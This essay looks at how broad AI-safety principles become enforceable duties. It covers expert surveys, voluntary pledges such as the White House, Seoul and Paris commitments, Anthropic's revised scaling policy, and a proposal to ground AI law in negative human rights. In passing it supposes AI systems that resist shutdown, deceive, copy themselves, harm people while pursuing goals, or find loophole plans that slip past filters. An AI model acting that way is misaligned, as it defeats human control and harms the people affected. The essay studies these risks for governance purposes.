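# Turning broad principles on long-term AI risk into binding law and managers' duties

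## Principles, rules and duties: the background

Governments, AI companies and researchers have endorsed many general statements saying that artificial intelligence should be safe, respect human rights and stay under human control. Such a statement binds nobody by itself. Somebody has to turn it into a duty before a court can enforce it, a regulator can inspect a company against it, or a board can dismiss an executive over it. A duty falls on an identifiable person or organisation and is definite enough for an outsider to tell whether they have met it. Lawmakers have turned principles into duties many times in older fields such as finance. This work is recent for AI, and it is hardest for the risks that are most difficult to estimate.

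Long-term AI risk is the risk of very large or irreversible harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control over it. "Long-term" refers to how far into the future the consequences would reach, but the harm could happen soon.

People disagree widely about how large this risk is. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) cites scholars who doubt that anyone will ever build artificial general intelligence (a system that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks), as well as surveys in which many researchers thought it could arrive within years or decades. More data may not settle the disagreement, because part of it is about what counts as data. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021), a paper on the split between researchers who study AI's present harms and those who study its future ones, discusses how to interpret the failures of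 today's systems. One researcher may see them as a small-scale preview of the trouble a far more capable system would cause, while another considers that extrapolation unjustified. The two may also differ on how probable a disaster must be before it warrants drastic action, and on whether policy written now will still fit the systems that exist in twenty years.

People who worry about different AI risks can still want the same policy. One person may support limits on publishing AI research that has obvious misuses because criminals could exploit the work or use it against vulnerable people, and another because she fears what happens when anyone can build much more advanced systems in the open. General principles are even easier to agree on. Somebody who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% and somebody who puts it at 30% can both sign a statement that advanced AI should stay under human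 control, since signing commits them to little and neither wants the opposite. Their disagreement returns when they have to decide how much money or how many months of delay they would accept to uphold that principle.

### Principles, rules and soft law

A principle states an aim and leaves open what people must do to meet it. Schuett and colleagues give the example that AI systems should be safe and secure. A rule requires or forbids a particular act. Their example is that developers must fine-tune models using reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people's judgements of a model's answers shape its later behaviour. An inspector could check compliance with this rule by reading the training records, but to check compliance with the principle she would have to judge how safe a system needs to be.

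Most requirements lie between a broad principle and a specific rule. "Test your models for dangerous capabilities" is more specific than "be safe", and "test them with this protocol before release" is more specific still.

Soft law consists of declarations, pledges and guidance that no court or regulator can enforce directly. Examples include the Bletchley Declaration, which came out of the first global summit on AI safety in 2023, and the AI principles that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have each published for themselves. *Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks* (Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues, 2025) lists all of these next to binding legislation, and a company's compliance staff may well read them side by side. "Soft law" describes a document's legal force and "principle" describes its wording, so a pledge can be very precise even though it isn't binding,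 and a statute can be very vague.

Principle-based regulation makes broad principles legally binding and lets companies decide, under supervision, how to comply. For example, the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic" risks, but leaves much of the method to them. The Act also uses a rule, a numerical threshold, to identify those models. Principles adapt better than rules but are harder to enforce, so legislators tend to mix the two.

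### Agreeing for different reasons

Two ideas from political and legal theory help explain why general principles attract so much support. The philosopher John Rawls asked how people with incompatible religious and moral views could share a conception of justice. His answer was an overlapping consensus, in which each group endorses the same political principles from within its own outlook. In an example from the online glossary Legal Theory Lexicon (2004), Catholics accept a set of ideas about justice for reasons from the natural law tradition, and secular humanists accept the same or similar ideas for their own reasons.

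Rawls (1987), in *On the Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, distinguished such a consensus from a mere *modus vivendi*, a settlement that rests on self-interest or group interest alone and holds only while circumstances happen to favour it. He was writing about the basic institutions of a democracy, so the distinction applies only loosely to AI, but it is useful. One company might endorse human control because its engineers believe that an uncontrolled system would be dangerous, and another because a summit is coming up and its investors are watching. Both have made the same commitment, but only the first has a reason to honour it once it becomes expensive.

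In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994) starts from judges, who must decide cases quickly alongside colleagues whose philosophies they do not share. He calls an agreement "incompletely theorized" when people settle on something without agreeing on every step from a general theory to a concrete result. They may disagree about the theory, as when people agree that the law should protect an endangered species, though one cares about nature for its own sake and another hopes for new medicines. They may disagree about the application, as when people agree that murder is wrong but disagree about abortion. They may also disagree about both, as when people accept that government must not discriminate by race but share neither a theory of equality nor a view on affirmative action.

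Sunstein was mainly interested in agreement on particular outcomes among people who disagree about theory. He noted that Rawls was more concerned with the reverse, agreement on abstractions among people who disagree about particulars. General statements on AI are mostly agreements of this second kind. They resemble the phrases legislators have used when setting up regulatory agencies, such as requirements that regulation be "feasible" or "reasonable", or provide a margin of safety. Those phrases let the legislators agree, and without that agreement many of the agencies might never have existed. The drawback, as Sunstein observes, is that people who were not parties to the agreement then supply most of its content. For AI, those people might be a regulator's staff, a standards committee, a judge, or the lawyers of the company the principle is supposed to restrain.

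Stix and Maas, who brought Sunstein's idea into AI policy, want the agreements to concern concrete measures, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests. They warn against settling for a statement like "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development". They argue that people who agree on such a statement stop discussing their real differences and still have no policy.

### What abstract wording postpones

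The political theorist Richard Bellamy points out in *Democracy as Public Law* that people who accept the same abstract list of rights can still disagree in good faith about what a right involves in a given case. *The Normality of Constitutional Politics* (2003), by Bellamy and Justus Schönlau, traces how drafters arrive at such abstract wording by following the convention that wrote the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and finished its work in October 2000.

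One dispute there concerned political parties at the European level. The convention's steering group first proposed that every citizen should have the right to found and join them. Members objected that this left out immigrants. The steering group then proposed letting everyone join a party but only citizens found one, and that failed too. In the end it dropped the article, and the Charter now mentions parties only in passing, under freedom of assembly. Bellamy and Schönlau call this "trimming", because the drafters chose wording abstract enough to fit several readings. They did something similar with religion. The French draft of the preamble referred to Europe's religious heritage, which the French government's representative would not accept, so the steering group changed the word to "spiritual". Some German members then secured a German version that reads "spiritual-religious", so the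 members reached agreement with texts that differ between languages.

The drafters secured a Charter by leaving others to decide later who holds a right and how far it reaches. In *The Negotiable Constitution*, a study of how legislatures limit constitutional rights, Webber argues that citizens frame rights so as to leave disputes about them "to a later day", expecting the disputes to arise. He does not regard this as a failure. Later decision-makers can settle these disputes with knowledge the drafters lacked, which is an advantage for a technology that changes as fast as AI.

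When a country adopts a charter of rights, its courts or legislature will sooner or later have to settle what the charter means, but a declaration on AI may have no institution to do this. Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023) propose building AI law on human rights because these already have wide support. In *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, they review the lists of AI principles published by governments, companies and international bodies, and find that almost all of them lack detail on what their terms mean, let alone on how to put them into practice. Where no institution supplies that detail, each company can choose the reading that suits it.

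### One principle, followed to a duty

Several dozen governments and the largest AI companies could all endorse the principle that advanced AI should remain under human control, but with different aims in mind. One minister might be worried about a system that resists attempts to shut it down, while another wants a civil servant to review automated decisions about welfare benefits. A general might want weapons to stay under the control of the chain of command, and a chief executive might want the publicity. If most of the signatories were thinking of welfare benefits, there was never much agreement about long-term risk, and this will become clear when the minister worried about shutdown asks for a law.

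"Advanced AI" is too vague a term for a statute, so drafters look for something they can measure, usually the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic calculations. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set one at 10^26. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would have been above the EU threshold but below the US one. As Schuett and colleagues stress, computation is also only a proxy for what a model can do. Capability is in turn only a proxy for risk, so a small but dangerous model can fall outside the law altogether. The wording of the duty also tends to weaken. "Should remain under human control" becomes "shall take reasonable measures to ensure", because few legislators will demand a guarantee that no company could honestly give.

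Somebody must then decide what "control" means. It could mean that a person approves every important action, that a person can halt the system at any moment, or that the developer can retrain it when it misbehaves. An AI agent that takes thousands of small steps an hour cannot wait for approval of each one. A stop button does little good if nobody notices a reason to press it, or if a copy of the model is running on a machine the company does not own. Suppose the regulator still chooses the stop button, and requires staff to be able to halt every running copy within ten minutes and to rehearse this every quarter. An inspector can check that, but a rehearsal with a system that cooperates reveals little about one that does not, which was the minister's worry. Allison-Hope and colleagues suggest that this level of detail often fits better in voluntary industry standards, which are easier to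 update than statutes. That is sensible, but it may let companies define most of the duty that binds them.

A duty on "the developer" falls on a company, and may not be assigned to anyone inside it. For example, the research team may assume that the security team looks after the stop button, while the security team assumes that the research team does. To prevent this, the law or the company's board can name a responsible person. Schuett and colleagues list a central risk function and a risk committee of the board among the measures that regulators could require. The appointment means little if the person named cannot delay a launch, because they would then answer for decisions that other people make.

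Failures in checking are harder to notice. The company sends the regulator a log, written by its own employees, that records its last four rehearsals as successful. An outside auditor might do better, as might a "red team" of independent testers who try to make the system misbehave, but much depends on what these outsiders see. An auditor whom the company selects and pays, and who reads only the documents the company provides, may be able to confirm only that a policy exists. The regulator cannot easily fill the gap either, if Schuett and colleagues are right to assume that regulators have limited expertise in frontier AI and limited access to information about it.

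As a sanction, a legislature can impose fines or make developers liable to compensate the people they harm. For most products, a penalty after an accident works reasonably well because it makes the next company more careful. After an irreversible loss of control, a penalty may come too late to be useful, and the damage could exceed what any company can pay. The law therefore has to treat a missed rehearsal as a breach, even though nothing has gone wrong yet and the company can plausibly dismiss the matter as paperwork. Some companies will skip the rehearsal and pay the fine if that costs less than interrupting the service.

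Six questions come out of this example, and one can put them to any pledge, statute or company policy on long-term AI risk:

1. Who agreed to the principle?
2. What legal form did it take?
3. Who settles its meaning?
4. Which person answers for it?
5. Who checks?
6. What follows a breach?

The answers can come from different institutions and in a different order. A board can name a responsible executive years before any legislature acts, and a court may decide what a phrase means only after a regulator has fined someone for ignoring it.

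## Finding broad support: declarations, expert surveys and company pledges

People who want to show that a principle for AI has broad support usually count how many published lists contain it, survey experts about it, or collect signatures on a pledge. All three methods can produce an impressive number, but only the people who sign a pledge have promised anything.

### Counting published lists

Companies, ministries and professional bodies began publishing principles for AI in large numbers after 2016. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) gathered 84 of these documents and identified eleven values in them. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73 documents, followed by justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. Solidarity was the least common, appearing in 6.

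Non-maleficence sounds closest to long-term AI risk and appears in 60 of the 84 documents, but the count doesn't show how many of those 60 were concerned with loss of control. Jobin and colleagues put security, safety, precaution and prevention in this category, and the harms described in the documents were mainly discrimination, violations of privacy and bodily injury. The collection ranges from the OpenAI Charter, which is about artificial general intelligence, to guidelines from Deutsche Telekom and a statement by radiologists.

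Sixty documents call for someone to be responsible for AI, but they rarely define responsibility and differ widely on who should bear it. Some name developers, while others name designers, "institutions" or the whole industry. They also differ on whether an AI system could itself be accountable.

Who writes such lists also matters. Private companies issued 19 of the documents and government agencies 18. The United States and Britain together account for 34, while no African or South American country issued one of its own. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, counts three times because it published three annual reports.

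*Worldwide AI Ethics*, a review of 200 guidelines first posted in 2022, found at least 17 recurring principles. But according to Nanowerk's *Researchers measure global consensus over the ethical use of AI*, most of those guidelines offered no practical way to carry out their principles and did not call for binding law.

### Asking experts

In a survey, at least, everyone responds to the same statements. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) surveyed specialists in spring 2023, a year before *From Principles to Rules*, on 50 statements about what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence should do. Of the 92 specialists invited, 51 replied, about half of them from those companies. They rated each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

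On average, 85.2% of respondents supported a given statement and 4.6% opposed it. Support reached 98% for assessing risks before release, testing for dangerous capabilities, third-party audits of models, restrictions on how customers use them, and red teaming.

The lowest-ranked practices are more informative. Notifying other companies before deploying a powerful model averaged only 0.4, and avoiding sudden jumps in capability averaged 0.6. Notifying a government averaged 0.9, but company staff gave it 0.5 and academics 1.5. On pausing development after finding dangerous capabilities, company staff averaged 1.4 and everybody else 1.9. With so few respondents, neither gap was statistically significant, and company staff were the most favourable group across all 50 statements. Still, they seem to have been less supportive of practices that would give the state an early look at their work or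 stop it.

Schuett and colleagues suspect that their abstract wording increased agreement. They call this a feature, since others can make a popular practice concrete later. That is reasonable if someone does so. Nearly all respondents wanted third-party audits, but the survey did not cover who should pay the auditor or what the auditor may see, and companies and regulators are likely to disagree about those details.

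The following year Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked whether particular measures would work. Their 76 experts judged 27 measures against four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The percentage who agreed that a measure would reduce the risk varied from one risk to another:

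| Measure | Experts who agreed it would be effective |
|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessment before deployment | 70–86% |
| Third-party audit before deployment | 62–87% |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 66–75% |
| Limits set by a third party that trigger an immediate halt | 51–78% |

These numbers are high, but the question assumed that the law would require each measure, that companies would carry it out well and that competent regulators would oversee it. An expert could answer favourably under those assumptions and still oppose the law or doubt that such regulators exist. Only 7.9% of the sample, about six people, worked in industry. The four risks also did not include loss of control, so the results are only indirect evidence about it.

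*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer and larger survey, which took 272 experts through three rounds in late 2025. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may revise their answers in later rounds. The experts rated 24 risks over the next five years. If governments and companies continued as they were, the average expert gave 18 of those risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. "Dangerous capabilities", which include the ability of systems to deceive people or spread copies of themselves, scored highest at 21.5%.

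"Catastrophic" here could mean a million deaths, but also $100 billion in losses, less than Hurricane Katrina caused. The experts' views on who should act are more useful for drafting a duty. They placed most responsibility on the developers of general-purpose AI and on governments, regulators and standards bodies, and judged users and the public the most vulnerable. Saeri and colleagues point out that the people best placed to reduce the risks are therefore not the ones most exposed to them.

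Researchers can also design a survey to find disagreement. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) describes a "policy Delphi" with 29 European experts, whose first round looked for the issues that divided them most, including the risks of AI and the gaps in EU law. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes asking American and Chinese experts what the risks are and which remedies are most promising. It predicts contradictory answers and no clear majority at present. This is a guess, since nobody has run the survey, but it fits a pattern in which experts readily agree that companies should assess risks but would probably agree much less about which risks matter and what would be enough to allow development to continue.

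### Asilomar, California and the OECD

The best-known early statement on long-term AI risk came from a conference held at Asilomar, California, in January 2017 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks. The institute kept only principles that at least 90% of voting participants supported, which left 23. Under one principle, risks from AI, especially catastrophic ones, should receive planning and mitigation "commensurate with their expected impact". This wording is clever because people who disagree about the size of the risk can each use their own estimate of the expected impact.

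Thousands of people signed the Asilomar AI Principles as individuals, so their signatures did not bind the companies and universities they worked for. In 2018 the California legislature endorsed the principles in a resolution that imposed no duty on any developer and gave no agency the job of following up. California did not pass a law specifically for frontier developers until 2025.

In May 2019, 42 governments adopted the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies. The principles call for AI to be fair, transparent, secure and safe, and for somebody to be accountable for it. China was not among the 42, but it accepted a version a month later through the G20 group of large economies. The principles are an OECD recommendation, which is not legally binding. Members are expected to follow it and the OECD reports on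 their progress, so governments face some pressure from their peers but no penalty.

*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a comparison of guidelines, finds fairness in both the Asilomar and the OECD texts, along with 15 other documents. The Asilomar text also asks for strict controls on systems that improve or copy themselves, while the OECD text of 2019 has nothing comparable, so counting shared principles can overstate how much the two agree. The OECD came somewhat closer in May 2024, when it added that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm. The same revision refers to the OECD's standards for responsible business conduct. Allison-Hope and colleagues commend this because it lets companies assess AI risks with procedures many of them already know.

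### The White House commitments, and who kept them

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, signed commitments on AI at the White House's request. Eight more signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. No Chinese developer signed, and neither did France's Mistral or Elon Musk's xAI. The companies made eight commitments. They would test their models with internal and external red teams, share information about risks with governments and one another, and protect unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters of a trained model. They would also reward outsiders who reported flaws, label AI-generated content, publish what their models could and could not do, research risks to society, and use AI to address major social problems.

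The commitments carried no penalty, and nobody had the job of checking them. They were to last until regulation covered the same issues.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked whether companies had kept their pledges. The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording, and searched each company's public documents up to the end of 2024. Two of them independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs, and the whole team settled disagreements. The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only months before the cut-off.

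The averages hide large differences between promises:

- All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which is also good marketing.
- Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had red-teamed for every type of risk the commitments named. The same two were alone in showing that they shared non-public information with the government.
- On protecting model weights the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.
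- Labelling AI-generated content averaged 92%, but half the companies made no audio or visual models and so had nothing to label. Among the eight that did, the average was 84%.

A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. The scores may therefore understate what companies did, since most had not promised to publish evidence and a company may have good reasons not to describe how it guards its weights. The scores could also overstate the pledge's effect, because the researchers could not establish what the companies would have done without it. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the early group's existing practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, part of what looks like compliance reflects what companies were doing before they signed.

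An earlier check by *MIT Technology Review*, which Wang and colleagues describe, relied on the companies' own answers. A year after the first pledges, the magazine wrote to the seven original signatories, and six replied. It found progress on red teaming and watermarking but less on sharing information and public reporting. The two methods have different weaknesses, so their broad agreement is somewhat reassuring.

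### Seoul, and Anthropic's change of course

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made stronger pledges on severe risks. Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu signed alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. Each company promised to publish a safety framework saying what level of severe risk would be intolerable and how it would stay below that level. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

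This is a much more definite promise than "AI should be safe", but each company sets its own level, so one signatory could stop at a point where another carries on. At a panel reported in Digital Watch's *From principles to practice* (2025), Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, said that most signatories had spent a lot of time working out their frameworks, but that the work was still experimental. Juha Heikkilä, a European Commission adviser, told the same panel that trust depends on knowing whether anyone has put such measures into practice and how well they work. The Seoul text asked companies to be open about this but did not provide for an inspector or penalties.

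Anthropic had made a similar promise on its own in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. In February 2026 it replaced the policy and dropped the unilateral commitment. It now promised to delay development if it judged both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised to publish regular reports on risk, and separately set out what it thought the whole industry should do.

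The company argued that if one developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping would not have helped anyone. A month earlier, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said at the World Economic Forum that they would favour slower development but doubted an international agreement was feasible.

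Critics answered that the old promise was meant to hold despite competition. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, warned that without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, cited the change when it organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company".

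Anthropic's argument has some merit, since a pause by one company might achieve little if its rivals hired its staff and took its customers. But Anthropic already had rivals in 2023, when it made the promise and took credit for it. The new condition also leaves Anthropic to judge both whether it is ahead and whether the danger is significant. It is debatable whether the new policy still satisfies the commitments the company signed in Seoul, and no institution has the authority to decide.

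### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic signed another pledge, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026), in the Turkish newspaper Sabah, lists the signatories as the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, four civil society organisations and ten companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral, Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs and Synthesia. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Britain's prime minister and the US treasury secretary took part in the meeting, but neither country is on the list.

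ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the fullest account of the promises. Developers promised to publish their systems' capabilities, limitations and known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate the systems, build ways to interrupt them, and strengthen internal oversight. Governments promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm, and planned confidential channels for whistleblowers. The joint evaluations are to cover loss of control as well as malicious use.

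This comes closer to a set of duties than the Asilomar text did, since it separates what developers must do from what governments must do and mentions loss of control. It is still not enforceable. The French presidency's communiqué gave neither a timetable nor a system of sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News in *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* that he objected to nothing in the text, but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up.

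### Did they all sign the same thing?

Companies can sign the same promise to build a way of interrupting a system without accepting the same duty. Synthesia, which sells AI-generated video, could interrupt its service by turning off its own servers. Mistral and Black Forest Labs release the weights of many of their models, and they cannot switch off a copy that somebody else has downloaded. All three could sign because the promise does not specify whether it covers only the systems a company runs itself or also restricts what it may release. The first reading would require little of developers who release weights, and they are unlikely to have intended the second.

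The White House commitments were similarly ambiguous, even about which models they covered. The July 2023 version applied to models more powerful than the industry's current frontier, while the September version applied to models more powerful than the signing company's own best. If a company well behind OpenAI released its strongest model yet, only the September version would cover it. The two researchers who scored the companies initially disagreed on about a quarter of the 480 decisions, partly because the wording was vague.

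Refusals are no easier to interpret. At an earlier Paris summit, in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration, while China signed. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* recounts that a British spokesperson complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security. The Americans reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity and the environment. A tally of refusals would group the two countries together, although a text that satisfied one might well have displeased the other.

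So the fact that many signed is weak evidence that many accept the same duty. A long list of signatories is still useful because it shows that refusing had become more awkward than signing, and because critics can quote the text when a signatory changes course. Anthropic's critics had a much easier case to make because the old promise was in writing.

Defenders of pledges argue more convincingly that a pledge can be useful without binding anyone if it helps lead to a law. Schuett and colleagues describe a sequence in which companies try out different practices, the best ones spread, standards bodies write them down and legislators adopt the standards. Something like this has happened. US state laws have made the frameworks that companies promised in Seoul compulsory for large developers, and the EU's code of practice includes similar documents. Legislators could require a safety framework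 more easily once several companies had written one and their lawyers knew what it looked like.

This is the strongest argument for pledges, but companies also influence which practices reach the legislature. They willingly publish their models' capabilities but have been much slower to show how they protect model weights or to accept a pause they cannot call off. A law that copies common practice may therefore adopt the practices that are easiest for companies. Jobin and colleagues also record the suspicion that companies use soft law to avoid regulation altogether. If so, a pledge could delay the law it is supposed to lead to.

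How useful a pledge is to legislators depends largely on its wording. Wang and colleagues recommend that each commitment state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company has met it, and that companies report publicly on their progress, perhaps six months after signing. They also want commitments to fit the signatory, since asking a company that trains no models to protect model weights makes little sense. Companies that signed the White House text agreed to "empower" their trust and safety teams. To score this, the researchers had to devise their own test, which required a company to identify such a team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Two of the 16 companies passed. A legislator could put that test into a bill with little change, but could make almost no use of the original wording.

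## A proposal to base AI law on negative human rights

A law on advanced AI could start from principles that courts already apply, instead of the lists that companies and summits have produced. Bajgar, an AI researcher at Oxford, and Horenovsky, a legal scholar in Prague, propose starting from human rights. They want governments to write these rights into an international treaty on AI, and engineers to train AI systems to recognise and avoid likely violations of the same rights.

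The proposal mainly addresses future systems that act on their own in many kinds of situations. Lawmakers usually write a narrow rule for each existing problem, but a capable system may find harmful ways of reaching its goal that no rule covers. A robot told to keep a house clean could do so very effectively by killing the residents or by never letting anyone in. A statute on cleaning robots probably wouldn't cover either action, but both clearly violate somebody's rights.

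### Why only negative rights

A negative right protects a person from interference, as the right not to be tortured does. A positive right entitles a person to something, such as schooling or a pension. Some rights combine the two; a right to health care mostly obliges the state to provide it, but also forbids anyone to stop a patient from reaching the hospital.

Bajgar and Horenovsky would require AI systems to respect only negative rights. They see positive rights as chiefly the state's job, and there is no reason why every AI system should have to provide pensions. Negative rights also seem less controversial internationally. Bajgar and Horenovsky would start with those that criminal law protects almost everywhere, such as life, security of the person, property and freedom from torture. Countries could add others once they agreed on them. One candidate, taken from the computer scientist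 Stuart Russell, is a right to mental security, which would include not being lied to by AI systems.

A list of prohibitions leaves the owners of AI systems free to pursue any other goals they like, so one safety requirement can apply to all of them. The proposal is meant to limit how bad things can get, and it acknowledges that a world whose AI systems never violated a right could still fall far short of what the technology might have achieved.

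They prefer rights to the "human values" that AI researchers often say a safe system should learn, because people disagree about values even within one country and nobody has defined them precisely. They think governments already have an overlapping consensus on rights, at least on basic protections such as the right to life.

### What a court would decide

The European Convention on Human Rights gives everyone "the right to liberty and security of person", but this wording offers an engineer very little guidance. Bajgar and Horenovsky therefore define a behaviour as complying with human rights if and only if a particular adjudication system (a court or a body that works like one) would judge that it does. The definition covers hypothetical behaviour as well as what an AI system has already done.

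The adjudicators would normally have to ask which rights are relevant, whether the system's conduct interferes with them, and whether the law justifies the interference. The last question matters because interference is often lawful. A police officer who arrests a burglar interferes with his liberty without violating his right to it.

The definition is related to legal realism, which is concerned with how courts actually behave. In 1897, the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described law as a prediction of what courts will do. This suits engineers, since a yes-or-no verdict on a described act is the kind of thing a machine can learn to predict. It does not help a judge, who would be predicting her own decision, so she needs the treaty's list of rights, earlier judgments and some way of handling conflicts between rights.

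To handle conflicts, the proposal uses the German legal philosopher Robert Alexy's distinction between principles and rules. The distinction rests on what judges do when two principles or two rules collide. Judges weigh principles against one another and try to satisfy each as far as the law and the facts allow. Free speech and privacy are principles in this sense. If an AI system that writes news reports obtained a minister's medical records, publishing them would serve free speech, and withholding them would protect her privacy. A court might allow publication if the illness affected her ability to govern, but forbid it if the records belonged to a private citizen.

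Judges apply rules without weighing them. When two rules conflict, one takes precedence, usually the more specific or the more recent. If one rule forbids killing and another permits it in self-defence, the second is an exception to the first. The ban on torture is one of the few human rights that work as a rule, because no public interest can outweigh it. The ban is worded as generally as many principles, so Alexy's "rules" differ from the specific, checkable rules that regulators write.

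Most human rights are principles, so an AI system would have to learn to weigh them as judges do. That is much harder than learning a list of prohibitions, and competent judges may weigh the same two rights differently.

### A treaty, national courts and commissions

Governments would first negotiate a convention that lists the protected rights. Bajgar and Horenovsky think the United Nations is the natural organisation to oversee it, but a smaller group could start and let others join, as happened with the OECD principles. Each country would then have to make AI manufacturers and operators accountable under its own law. Cases against companies would go to national or EU courts, perhaps to new courts that specialise in AI. They would reach the international level only when a state seemed to be breaking the convention or failing to protect people.

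At that level, the authors suggest an agency with its own monitoring and a hierarchy of commissions, the lowest of which could be national bodies. A lower commission facing a new question could ask a higher one for its opinion, much as national courts refer questions to the European Court of Justice. The higher commissions would keep decisions consistent where companies need predictability and leave countries some freedom where their values differ.

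Case law would slowly make the convention's meaning more definite. The commissions could also issue advisory opinions before anyone had suffered harm. These would matter more than in ordinary human rights law, because the authors expect only a small minority of behaviours to ever reach an adjudicator.

Private firms would do most of the everyday work. They would supply training examples, write technical standards, audit systems and sell software that recognises risks to rights. The authors compare this software to an automated lawyer. Developers could do some of this work in-house. The arrangement would be weak if the firms depended on the developers for their income. The authors want governments to regulate and monitor the firms strictly, but do not say who should pay them or which person inside a company would answer for a violation.

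Bajgar and Horenovsky take some encouragement from the mostly successful effort to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. The European Parliament has called for an international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, covering technologies with global effects on security and society. The resolution, which binds no government, passed by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions, according to the Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*. It also proposed adding a right to "algorithmic transparency" to the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. A right to be told how a system reached a decision is closer to a positive right than to the negative rights Bajgar and Horenovsky would start with.

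### Predicting the verdict

A court cannot approve every action of an AI system in advance, so the system would have to predict the verdict itself. A trained model would estimate, from each plan and its circumstances, how likely the adjudicators would be to find a violation and how serious it would be. The system would discard any plan whose risk was above a set limit, and risk below the limit would still count against a plan. If the estimate was too uncertain, the system would fall back on something people had already approved, ask a human, or do nothing if that was safe.

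The model could learn from people's ratings of the system's plans, though people could not rate very many. It could also learn from the more than 60,000 judgments issued by the European Court of Human Rights, but the defendants were governments, and no judgment covers the more unusual things an AI system might do. Some constraints don't require the model to learn any law. For example, a warehouse robot that always keeps a minimum distance from people is unlikely to injure them.

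Court documents can also reflect the decision they are used to predict. An early program seemed able to predict the European court's decisions from case documents. Pasquale and Cashwell objected that this was not prediction, because the court had released the documents together with its decisions. A court that has already reached a decision may also state the facts in a way that favours it. Bajgar and Horenovsky accept both points and suggest that a system might write the case for both the prosecution and the defence before predicting the result.

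They also tested GPT-3, a language model from 2020. They described a plan in which a video service steers a user towards conspiracy theories because believers click more predictably, and asked whether the plan violated the spirit of human rights. GPT-3 answered that it did, and named freedom of thought. They presented this only as an illustration and did not think GPT-3 could make such judgments reliably.

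Other researchers have since taken up similar ideas. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes how people working on AI alignment, or making AI systems behave as people intend, draw on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and on the way courts reason from earlier cases. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) extends the approach to law in general. It suggests, for example, that providers of coding agents regularly test whether their products comply with intellectual property law and publish the results, a modest duty that a regulator could already write into a rule.

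A model can interpret a right stated in plain language in more than one way. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contains two versions of a rule on privacy, family and property. One requires a model's answers to "respect" these rights, and the other requires them not to "infringe upon" them. A lawyer could argue that the first requires more. According to the paper, AI research has largely neglected such ambiguity, although lawyers have long studied it.

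A system can also satisfy the wording of a law while defeating its purpose. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) warns that an advanced agent that cannot carry out its preferred plan may pick the nearest one that technically complies. Bajgar and Horenovsky give this as a reason to use general rights instead of precise technical limits. They also want developers to train the whole system to respect rights instead of adding a separate filter at the end. A filter would lead training to reward the rest of the system for finding plans that the filter fails to catch.

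### How large the penalty must be

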